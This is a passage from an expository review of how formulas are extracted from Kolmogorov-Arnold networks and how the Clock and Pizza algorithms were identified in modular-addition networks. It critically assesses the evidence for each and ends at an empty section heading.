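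After simplification and refitting, the program returned the correct formula in this case and for xy and xy/z. Harvey and colleagues don't report the error before refitting, so their examples show why accuracy is lost but not how much. All three final networks had a single hidden node followed by an exponential, the case in which the curves are essentially unique.

The method did much worse on functions of one variable, where a KAN has the most freedom to split a function. The language model alone failed to find seven of 20 such functions. With a KAN added, it found only one of the seven, 2e^(−3x) + e^(−x). It still missed the other six, including one as simple as e^(cos x) minus a constant.

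Noise and narrow ranges caused errors even on a single curve. With 3 per cent noise, the language model fitted the straight line y = x with

2.17x − 11.2 sin(0.109x) + 0.053.

Between 0.1 and 5, where the data lay, this formula closely approximates a straight line, much as the slow cosine approximates x². At x = 50, the formula gives about 117. When the program was given a Bessel function, a wave that slowly dies away, with inputs from −3 to 3, it closely approximated the function with polynomials and trigonometric functions. It identified the function correctly only when the inputs ran from −10 to 10 and the prompt included an instruction for the model to prefer special functions.

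### Choosing functions by the whole network's error

*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* instead tests each candidate function inside the network. The method takes the most important edge that is still a spline, replaces the spline with a library function, trains the whole network for 100 steps, and records the error. It then restores the network and tries the next function. After trying them all, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves to the next edge.

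The authors compared this with isolated fitting on ten physics formulas from SRBench, a standard benchmark, using a library of 25 functions. They varied the number of hidden nodes, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds, one at a time. The table gives the median squared error on test data for six of the ten formulas.

| Formula to recover | Isolated choice | In-network choice |
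|---|---|---|
| Friction, μN | 9.49 | 0.0331 |
| Kinetic energy, ½m(u² + v² + w²) | 69.4 | 0.643 |
| Newtonian gravity, from coordinates | 0.0992 | 0.000248 |
| Relativistic mass, m/√(1 − v²/c²) | 0.0736 | 0.00238 |
| Field of an electric dipole | 0.00258 | 0.00237 |
| Bohr magneton, qh/(4πm) | 0.000217 | 0.000672 |

The in-network choice had the lower median on nine of the ten formulas, though some differences were tiny. Replacing the splines with sums of bell-shaped curves also helped. With those curves, isolated fitting had the lowest median of any method on three formulas, including the Bohr magneton.

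The friction law is a simple product of two variables, and these networks had multiplication nodes. If both variables range from 1 to 5, as in the original benchmark, the variance of the product is about 26, so isolated fitting typically missed more than a third of the variance.

Even the in-network error of 0.0331 is far above the near-zero error an exact formula would have on noiseless data. The function may be wrong, or training may have been too short for the constants to settle. We can't tell which from the study, because it measures prediction error and doesn't count correct formulas.

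Two choices in the comparison may exaggerate the gain. The authors switched off the software's preference for simple functions because they consider its complexity scores arbitrary, and they acknowledge that the methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Giving isolated fitting the same extra training would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of functions.

### Different seeds and settings

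The same study repeated each extraction with three seeds at fixed settings. On kinetic energy, isolated fitting had an average error of 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210. One seed must therefore have had an error of nearly 3,900 and the other two far smaller ones, so a single run could have given either kind of result. The in-network choice had an average error of 0.735 with a standard deviation of 0.394.

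KANs are also sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) sampled 2,472 combinations and found many that predicted badly, although small changes to the best combination did little harm. The study concerns prediction, but a formula extracted from a network that predicts badly is unlikely to be right.

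Two KANs can learn different curves and still compute the same formula. For positive numbers, one KAN may compute xy as exp(log x + log y), as in the language-model experiment, while another uses squares, as in the original KAN work. Comparing two runs therefore requires simplifying both complete formulas, or at least comparing their values over a wide range. The in-network study reports more consistent formulas across runs, but it bases this only on inspection and gives no count.

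### Removing too much or too little

Pruning can leave parts of a network that the formula doesn't need. In the language-model experiment on exp(sin(πx) + y²), it left a superfluous layer. Harvey and colleagues noticed that several curves were nearly straight, removed a layer by hand and retrained the network. If they had named the curves before removing the layer, the formula would have been longer than necessary.

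Pruning too early can remove a function the formula needs. The in-network study also tried a faster method in which every edge starts as a mixture of all 25 functions, with weights learned during training. Periodic pruning keeps only the functions with the largest weights. On kinetic energy and gravity, none of the three seeds gave a usable result. The authors suspect that pruning discarded suitable functions before the weights had settled, and that a gentler schedule might help.

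Bagrow and Bongard gave each edge of a KAN a gate that training can close, and penalized every open gate. On ten formulas from the Nguyen benchmark, a common test for symbolic regression, gates alone produced smaller networks but worse predictions on every problem. Gates can't remove a superfluous layer, because the signal still has to pass through it. When training could also choose the number of layers, the networks were generally smaller and more accurate than ordinary KANs. Bagrow and Bongard report that the method can still be sensitive to seeds and starting values, and they don't say how often it recovered the formulas.

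Their other method, from *Softly Symbolifying*, puts the gates inside each curve. A curve is a sum of familiar functions, waves, polynomials and a spline, and each term has its own gate. Training minimises

½ log(MSE) + βk·log(n)/(2n),

where MSE is the mean squared error, n the number of training examples, k the expected number of parameters in use and β the strength of the penalty. A spline counts for many parameters, so the network keeps one only if it reduces the error enough.

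On the Nguyen problems, the new method never lowered the median symbolic fidelity compared with an ordinary KAN and raised it in 114 of 180 comparisons, but its predictions were less accurate. Bagrow and Bongard tried three network shapes on each problem and counted a fit as good if its typical error was at most 1 per cent of the target's standard deviation. Ordinary KANs met this standard in 29 of 30 cases, and the new method in 23.

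| Formula | Where the new method missed the standard | R² |
|---|---|---|
| sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 | Both larger networks | 0.952 and 0.804 |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | Both larger networks | 0.999 and 0.996 |
| √x | Both larger networks | 0.999 and 0.999 |
| 2 sin(x)cos(y) | Smallest network | about 0 |

The smallest network has no hidden nodes, so it can only add a function of x to a function of y and can't represent the product in the last row. Ordinary KANs also failed on that product.

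The first row is more worrying because the formula was wrong despite a symbolic fidelity of 100 per cent. Sums of two functions matched every active curve in the network at an R² of 0.9999, but the network had an R² of 0.804, so the formula missed about a fifth of the variance. The paper doesn't report how often the complete expression was correct, so these figures are not recovery rates.

A strong penalty also removed the chaos from the typical model of a simulated three-species ecosystem. The true system is chaotic, with nearby trajectories separating at an average rate of 0.00814 per unit of time. At the strongest penalty tested, short formulas matched nearly all the curves, but the models' median separation rate was practically zero, even though the typical error in predicting one step ahead was only 0.00027.

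### Rearranging a formula until it resembles the law

A KAN's formula rarely comes out in textbook form, so researchers often rearrange it, and this can create a resemblance that wasn't there. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained KANs on the masses of families of particles. The formula in the title, from the 1960s, relates the mass M to two quantum numbers, isospin I and hypercharge Y:

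M = aY + b[I(I + 1) − Y²/4] + c.

One family, the decuplet, contributed only four distinct masses. The researchers copied each one 1,000 times, so the noise-free test data repeated the training data. After some algebra, the KAN's formula was

M = 20.66 I(I + 1) − 181.2Y − 8.67Y² + 1344.5.

In the law, the coefficient of Y² is −0.25 times that of I(I + 1). Here it is −0.42 times. The final published version looks much better, with a ratio of −0.26:

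M = 348.03 I(I + 1) − 672.27Y − 90.51Y² + 689.73.

But Y equals 2I − 2 for every particle in this family, so I(I + 1) − Y²/4 − 3Y/2 − 2 is always zero. The final formula is the earlier one plus 327.37 times this expression. Adding a large enough multiple of it to any starting formula would bring the ratio close to −0.25, so the resemblance is not evidence that the network found the law.

He and colleagues also left out one particle, the omega, and predicted its mass from the other three. This is a better test, but the prediction hardly needs a network, because a straight line through the other three masses gives 1,684 MeV (the usual unit of particle mass), close to the measured 1,672.

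### Comparisons with ordinary symbolic regression

The largest comparison comes from the developers of a KAN method, so it isn't independent. In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) tested their program on physics formulas with realistic input ranges. The table shows the percentage of formulas that their program and PySR each recovered.

| Problems | PySR | KAN-SR | PySR, irrelevant inputs added | KAN-SR, irrelevant inputs added |
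|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.0 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 30.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 | 55.0 |
| Hard | 4.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Unlike most results for KANs, these are counts of recovered formulas, though the PySR figures come from an earlier paper. Besides reading curves, KAN-SR can first try a list of ready-made formulas, then look for symmetries that split the problem into smaller ones. The paper doesn't report how many formulas each step found. In these tests KAN-SR used only single-layer networks, which avoids having to compose curves. The results are good evidence that breaking a problem into parts helps, but they don't show that one can read a law from a deeper KAN.

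Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also simulated a fermentation in which crowding slows the growth of microbes. The true growth rate contains the factor 121.87/(X + 121.87), where X is the concentration of microbes. The extracted equations omit this factor but still follow the test data closely, because it changes growth by at most about 5 per cent under the simulated conditions. The microbes convert only 7 per cent of their food into new mass, so X can't exceed about 7. Starting some runs with a much denser culture would have exposed the omission.

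Even without knowing the true equations, there is also reason to doubt the extracted ones, because their saturation constants disagree. Growth, food consumption and product formation are proportional to one another in this system, so their equations should share the same constant, but the extracted values are 103.5, 118.8 and 129.5.

### What to ask of a KAN formula

To judge a formula, a reader needs the complete formula's error before and after refitting, along with the trained network's error. Only the error before refitting tests the formula against the network, and the R² of individual edges can't replace it.

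It also helps to see the leading alternatives for each edge and the whole formula's error with each one. *Refining Heuristic Predictors of Fractional Chern Insulators using Machine Learning* (2025), a study of exotic states of matter, similarly generates several formulas from each KAN, all with high R² on every edge, then evaluates the complete formulas.

Other useful requests depend on how the authors got their result:

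- If they trained several networks, ask how many gave the same simplified formula, with which seeds and sizes, and how many runs they discarded.
- If they pruned, ask whether restoring a removed edge or deleting another one, followed by retraining, changes the error.
- If they restricted the library or rearranged the result, ask for the automatic formula too, and for any relation between the inputs that makes different formulas equivalent.
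- If the data cover a narrow range, ask for predictions well outside it.

Researchers who extract a formula from a Kolmogorov-Arnold network should also run an ordinary symbolic regression program on the same data, allowing it the same functions and a similar amount of computation. If the program finds a shorter formula that is equally accurate, the network did not improve the search.

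## The trigonometric formula in modular-addition networks

The formulas so far came from search programs or libraries of familiar functions, but the best-known formula for what a transformer computes came from reading the network's weights. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and concluded that the networks turn numbers into angles, add the angles, and use cosines to find the answer. Anyone can work out the correct answer for every input, so the only question is whether the network computes its answers the way the formula describes.

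### The task and grokking

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. In the main experiment p is 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17, the remainder of 130 divided by 113. Both a and b run from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network is a one-layer transformer that reads a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns a and b each into a list of 128 numbers, and four parallel attention heads bring information about them to the position of the equals sign. An MLP with 512 neurons processes the result. The network then outputs 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer c. The probability it gives to an answer is proportional to e raised to that answer's logit. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability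 given to the right answer. It is 4.73 when the network gives all 113 answers equal probability, and close to 0 when the network is almost certain of the right answer.

Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. This late jump is called grokking, which researchers at OpenAI first reported in 2022.

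### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

The proposed algorithm places each number a on a circle at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of full turns around the circle as a goes from 0 to 113.

1. For a few frequencies, the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of the two angles A = w_k·a and B = w_k·b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these waves together and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

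   cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B,

   sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B.

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights rotate the result back by that answer's angle, C = w_k·c:

   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C.

4. The output weights also add up the frequencies, each with a positive weight α_k. Since A + B − C equals w_k(a + b − c), this gives

   logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k·cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

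A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens here only when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the network never has to divide or find a remainder. For example, at frequency 14, the angles for a = 50 and b = 80 are about 70.1° and 328.1°. They add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° after subtracting a full turn. The correct answer, 17, has the same angle.

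Nanda and colleagues called this method Fourier multiplication, after Fourier analysis, which breaks patterns into waves. Later papers usually call it the Clock, as McCracken and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest logit, but the margin is small. Because 113 is prime, for any k some wrong answer lies 1/113 of a turn away from the right one. Its cosine is cos(2π/113), while the right answer's is 1, so the margin is only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. With k = 14, the closest wrong answers are 8 too high and 8 too low, because 8 × 14 is 112, one less than 113.

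Adding a second frequency removes these rivals. At a distance of 8 from the right answer, the wave with k = 14 has the value 0.998, but the wave with k = 35 is at −0.990. Both waves are high at a distance of 16 (0.994 and 0.961), where a third wave, k = 52, is at −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56.)

The table gives the right answer's lead over the next most probable answer when all the waves have equal weight. The last column gives the weight each wave would need for a lead of 10, which makes the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as the next. The three sets in the middle rows come from networks that Nanda and colleagues trained.

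| Frequencies | Lead at weight 1 | Weight needed for a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 6,500 |
| 38, 41 | 0.15 | 66 |
| 14, 15, 26 | 0.54 | 19 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 | 4.1 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 0.18 |

There are only 56 distinct nonzero frequencies because k and 113 − k give the same cosine. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which would explain why training settles on several frequencies.

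It is less clear why the network stops at three, four or five frequencies, since with all 56 the waves cancel almost completely at every wrong answer. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes this limiting case, in an MLP, as a modular delta function, which has a single spike at the right answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary two-layer networks with p = 23 that used all 11 available frequencies. (Jianliang He is not the He of the particle-mass formulas.) McCracken and colleagues note that transformers use far fewer frequencies than one-layer MLPs. The number of terms in the formula therefore depends on the type of network as well as the task.

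### A formula found by hand

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a 2022 blog post by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, gave the first account of the algorithm. Lieberum noticed that the network's weights and activations were strongly periodic, and Nanda worked out the algorithm from there. No program searched for the formula, so readers can't check a list of candidates or a selection score, or count the ideas that were considered and dropped.

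The main protection against a chance fit is that the formula has few adjustable parts. It describes 113³, or 1,442,897, logits with five weights and a choice of five frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, which is few compared with the possible patterns in so many logits. The researchers also took the frequencies from the network's weights rather than testing combinations for the best fit.

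Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network had only one layer and was trained on one simple task.

### Periodic weights

The first line of evidence is that waves of only a few frequencies appear throughout the network. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, but in a random embedding all 56 frequencies would have roughly equal strength. In the trained embedding, only six stood out: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The output of one attention head varied with frequency 35, and that of the first MLP neuron with frequency 42.

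Only five of the six frequencies in the embedding (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) play a significant role after it. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. Nanda and Lieberum don't know why the embedding includes the sixth, 31. As with quantities found by probes, a clear pattern in the weights may contribute nothing to the answer. Periodic weights also aren't enough to identify the algorithm, since the same waves can be combined in other ways, as in the alternative Pizza algorithm.

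### Ten directions into the output

The second line of evidence concerns the matrix that turns the activations of the 512 neurons into 113 logits. Its output could depend on up to 113 independent combinations of neurons, but Nanda and colleagues approximated the matrix with ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder had a norm less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's own. The output weights therefore take ten numbers from the MLP and turn each into a wave across the possible answers, as the third step of the algorithm requires.

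This fit is very close, but it concerns only how the network uses the ten numbers, so Nanda and colleagues also checked what the numbers are. If the network follows the algorithm, each should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)). The researchers recorded the ten numbers for all pairs (a, b) and found that a single term of this kind explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance of each.

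The coefficients are more convincing than the percentages. For the cosine at frequency 52, the two largest terms were

60.5·cos(w₅₂a)·cos(w₅₂b) − 65.5·sin(w₅₂a)·sin(w₅₂b).

The identity for cos(w₅₂(a + b)) requires these two numbers to be equal, and they came out close even though nothing in the fit forced them to. The spring law from the graph networks was convincing for the same reason. The mismatch is equivalent to adding −2.5·cos(w₅₂(a − b)) to 63·cos(w₅₂(a + b)). That term accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variance, while the formula misses 2.6 per cent, so most of the missing variance must come from something else.

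### Single neurons

As a third line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with a polynomial in the waves of one frequency. The polynomial has nine terms: a constant, the four waves from the embedding, and the four products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the best polynomial explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The neurons also formed groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons fitted with frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

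The attention heads gave similar results. The share of attention that each head gives to a rather than b is close to 0.5 plus a difference of waves at one frequency. This formula explains 97.9 to 99.1 per cent of the variance. Two of the heads help multiply the waves, while the other two seem only to make them larger.

These fits are looser than the earlier ones. Each neuron has its own nine constants and its own choice of frequency, and 79 neurons fall below the threshold. Nanda and Lieberum found one group of neurons that are always active and don't belong to any frequency, and they aren't sure what these neurons are for. A polynomial describes a neuron's output, but it doesn't explain how the neuron could multiply two waves when it only adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero.

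Nanda and colleagues write that they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes their result the same way. In a later review of the blog post, however, Nanda writes that they didn't fully understand some details of the network.

### Changing the network

The first three lines of evidence come from examining the unmodified network. For the fourth, the researchers changed the network and measured the loss to find out what its answers depend on.

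| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in each neuron | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

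Removing the ten directions makes the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improves it. This is strong evidence that the network's answers depend on the ten numbers and on little else in the MLP.

The researchers also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. The loss rose significantly only when they removed one of the five key frequencies. The other 51 serve as a control, since they show that removing a frequency isn't harmful in itself.

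In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used random frequencies as a control in a different type of network, MLPs with two hidden layers, trained with p = 31. They removed frequencies from the input weights instead of the logits. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs for networks trained in the usual way, after either keeping only six of the 15 frequencies or removing six.

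| Six frequencies | Accuracy if kept | Accuracy if removed |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 86% | 19% |
| Chosen at random | 40% | 62% |

The strongest frequencies matter most, but these networks have no sharp division between key frequencies and the rest. They needed about ten of the 15 to reach full accuracy.

Editing the logits shows which waves the final output contains, but not how the network produced them. Replacing neurons with polynomials tests the algorithm better, because the output weights still have to turn the polynomials into answers. Replacing 433 neurons raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The 12,769 pairs are the only possible inputs, so this formula, unlike the force laws, needs no test on unfamiliar inputs.

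### A formula that outperforms the network

To test the complete formula, Nanda and colleagues fitted the five weights α_k to the network's logits. The fitted formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The lower loss is poor evidence that the network computes the formula. Every cosine in the formula peaks at the right answer, so any five positive weights give the right answer for all 12,769 pairs. The logits are also the network's final output, so no later layer takes the replacement as input. The experiment in effect replaces the network with a correct formula that shares only its frequencies and five fitted weights with the network.

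Sager and colleagues fitted a formula in a + b − c to their networks' logits, using only the training pairs, and it classified every unseen pair correctly. Any network that gets its training pairs right would pass this test, even one that had only memorised them. A formula that depends only on a + b − c can fit only the average logit at each distance from the right answer. On the training pairs, the right answer always has the highest logit, so it also has the highest average, and the formula therefore picks the right answer for every other pair too. In their standard networks, the formula explained just 57 per cent of the variance in the logits but still had perfect accuracy.

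The 95 per cent figure and the interventions inside the network are better evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that correctly predicting the activations at each successive layer is a reason to believe that an explanation matches how the network works and not only its outputs. Unlike the replaced logits, the ten projections and the neuron fits are predictions of this kind.

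The lower loss shows that the 5 per cent of the variance the formula leaves out slightly hurts the network on unseen pairs. As with Newton's law in the solar-system rollouts, the formula is a cleaned-up version of what the network computes. The omitted part could be random error or a remnant of the memorised answers, which would help on the training pairs and hurt on the others. Comparing the formula's effect on the two sets of pairs would help to distinguish these possibilities.

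The improvement is also tiny in absolute terms. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 99.99998 per cent, and the formula raises this to about 99.999995 per cent. Removing the skip connection, which lets information bypass the MLP, raised the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, and Nanda and colleagues ignore this path in their analysis because the loss remains so small. By the same standard, the formula and the network perform equally well.

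### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the algorithm allowed the researchers to look for it during training, before the network could answer unseen pairs. They defined two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only their constant part and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do with the formula's components alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. This removal should disrupt answers that come from the algorithm but not memorised answers, which should be spread over many frequencies.

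| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, training and test loss hardly change, but excluded loss rises, which means that the network relies more and more on the key frequencies for pairs it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers. During grokking, the network therefore changes much more gradually than its test accuracy does.

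Weight decay appears to drive the change. The total size of the weights falls during circuit formation and then more steeply during cleanup. In a network trained without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked. However, networks trained instead with dropout, another form of regularisation that switches off random neurons during training, also grokked in some runs.

Both measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can't be used to predict grokking before it happens. Nanda and colleagues suggest removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest excluded loss, which would avoid the problem. They acknowledge that they still couldn't predict when grokking will happen.

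The measures also mix training and test pairs. Nanda and Lieberum point out that they calculated excluded loss with coefficients fitted to all the pairs. Restricted loss has a similar weakness, because the waves in a + b are extracted from training and test pairs together, so memorised answers could affect the result for unseen pairs. The effect is probably small, because restricted loss stayed high during the memorisation phase, when it would have fallen if memorised answers alone could lower it.

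Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found the same hidden progress without using key frequencies. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer at p = 31 and examined a period of 7,500 training steps, fixed in advance. Over this period the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent. At intervals they fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. These layers reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did. The useful features were therefore present well before the network's own output layer used them well. The networks were trained with an unusual rule, so the result supports gradual progress in general but not the exact phases.

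The training phases may not be the same in every network. Jianliang He and colleagues trained networks on 75 per cent of the pairs at p = 23 and found two stages of generalisation after memorisation. The test loss drops sharply in the first stage, while the weights are still growing. In the transformer, the weights were shrinking by the time the circuit formed, and the test loss dropped only afterwards. In both accounts, weight decay removes frequencies that the final solution doesn't need.

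### Other seeds, primes and depths

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings and different random seeds. The same form of formula appeared in all four, but with different key frequencies. Each network had three or four, such as 40, 44 and 53, or 2, 9, 19 and 31. Single waves in a + b explained 92.7 to 99.3 per cent of the variance in the projections. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it to about a quarter of its original value.

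They then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers, the prime and the type of regularisation. The table shows how much of the variance in the logits the formula explained in networks that generalised.

| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies | Variance explained | Highest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 40% to 90% of pairs | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9% to 99.0% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0% to 91.8% | 0.065 |
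| p = 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 88.5% to 98.2% | 0.0003 |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 95.2% to 98.5% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dropout of 20% of neurons | 3 | 8 to 9 | 71.3% to 74.2% | 0.45 |
| Dropout of 50% of neurons | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1% to 89.4% | 0.02 |

Grokking appeared less consistently than the formula. Networks with p = 53 generalised only after the researchers made the weight decay five times as strong. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised immediately, as did networks with p = 401 trained on 30 per cent. The paper's table of formulas has no entry for p = 401, so the largest prime with a reported fit is 113.

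Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network trained with weight decay that generalised uses some variation of the algorithm. They don't define what counts as a variation, or how low the explained variance must be for a network to count as an exception. The hardest case is the network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs. Its formula has just two frequencies, 38 and 41, and explains only 63.9 per cent of the variance, yet the network is almost perfectly accurate. With two equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores only 0.15 higher than the runner-up for each unit of weight, so the waves would have to be very large to produce such a low loss. The network may have had another frequency that the researchers' cutoff missed, or it may have relied on something outside the formula. Removing everything except the two frequencies from its logits would help to distinguish between these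 explanations, but the paper reports fits, not frequency ablations, for these later runs.

The lower percentages in the table also don't rule out another algorithm. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from the Pizza algorithm and fitted the Fourier formula to them. The formula explained 81 per cent of the variance, more than it did for four of the table's 27 trained networks.

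## Rival formulas that give the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers with p = 59 and found that some use a method they called the Pizza. It averages two points on a circle, whereas the Clock multiplies waves. Both methods start from the same circular embeddings and give the same answer for every pair, so perfect accuracy and a short list of frequencies are not enough to tell which method a network uses.

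### Averaging two points on a circle

Let A = w_k·a and B = w_k·b be the angles of a and b on the circle, as before. The Pizza finds the midpoint of the two points, which takes only addition. Two standard identities give the midpoint's position:

cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A + B)/2) · cos((A − B)/2),

sin A + sin B = 2 sin((A + B)/2) · cos((A − B)/2).

The midpoint lies in the direction (A + B)/2, at a distance of cos((A − B)/2) from the centre, where a negative distance means the opposite direction.

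An ordinary clock face shows how this works. Each pair below adds up to 4 o'clock, which is 120° from the top.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 0.87 | 120° |
| 0 and 4 | 60° | 0.50 | 120° |
| 6 and 10 | 240° | 0.50 | 480°, the same as 120° |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 | none |

Midpoints with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle makes both ends of a line give the same result. A network can do this with absolute values, because

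|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

This is exact at multiples of 45° and off by at most 0.17 elsewhere. An MLP can compute an absolute value from two neurons, one that keeps positive inputs and one that keeps negative ones. With t = (A + B)/2, the result is roughly |cos((A − B)/2)|·cos(A + B), and the same trick with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The output weights then compare the result with each possible answer c, as in the Clock:

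logit(c) ≈ Σ_k |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The formula differs from the Clock's only in the factor that depends on a − b. For any one pair, this factor scales every answer's score at a given frequency equally, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. With p = 59 no two points are exactly opposite, but the pairs closest to opposite keep less than 3 per cent of the signal at that frequency. Other frequencies compensate, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

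Zhong and colleagues traced this method through the weights of one network without attention. For one frequency, 44 hidden units combined to closely match a wave of the doubled angle.

### Why variance explained is not enough

The Fourier formula fits artificial Pizza logits well because it differs from the Pizza formula only in replacing the factor |cos((A − B)/2)| with a constant. That factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the best constant explains (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the variance. Sager and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explains the same share of the variance in artificial Clock logits.

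Zhong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying both formulas to the same network, a transformer with constant attention, which always gives a and b the same weight. They kept one circle of the embedding at a time and removed the rest. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. With only one circle, the network failed at particular values of a − b, as expected from the extra factor in the Pizza formula. In a transformer with ordinary attention, accuracy after the same removal did not depend on a − b.

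### Two tests

From these differences, Zhong and colleagues built two tests that anyone can run on a trained network.

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine of the angle between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are identical and it scores 1. In the Clock, the gradient for each input depends on the other input. Differentiating the formula shows that the two gradients at each frequency differ by the angle A − B, so an ideal Clock averages 0 over all pairs.

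Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal Pizza scores 0 because its correct-answer logit depends only on a − b.

| Test | Ideal Pizza | Ideal Clock | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 1 | 0 | 0.994 | 0.334 |
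| Distance irrelevance | 0 | undefined | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention looks like a Pizza on both tests. The other network is harder to classify because its gradient symmetry is a third of the way from the ideal Clock to the Pizza. Its distance irrelevance is only weak evidence for the Clock, because an ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit and so leaves no variation to measure. A high distance irrelevance means only that the correct logits vary for reasons other than a − b.

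Sager and colleagues' networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, about what random variation alone would give with p = 31. Adding the Pizza's terms to the Fourier formula improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits. These results rule out the Pizza, but they don't establish that the networks multiply waves as the Clock does. The networks are MLPs that receive a and b side by side. Zhong and colleagues had found that a similar kind of MLP generally has very high distance irrelevance, even though it has no attention to do the multiplying.

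### The attention setting

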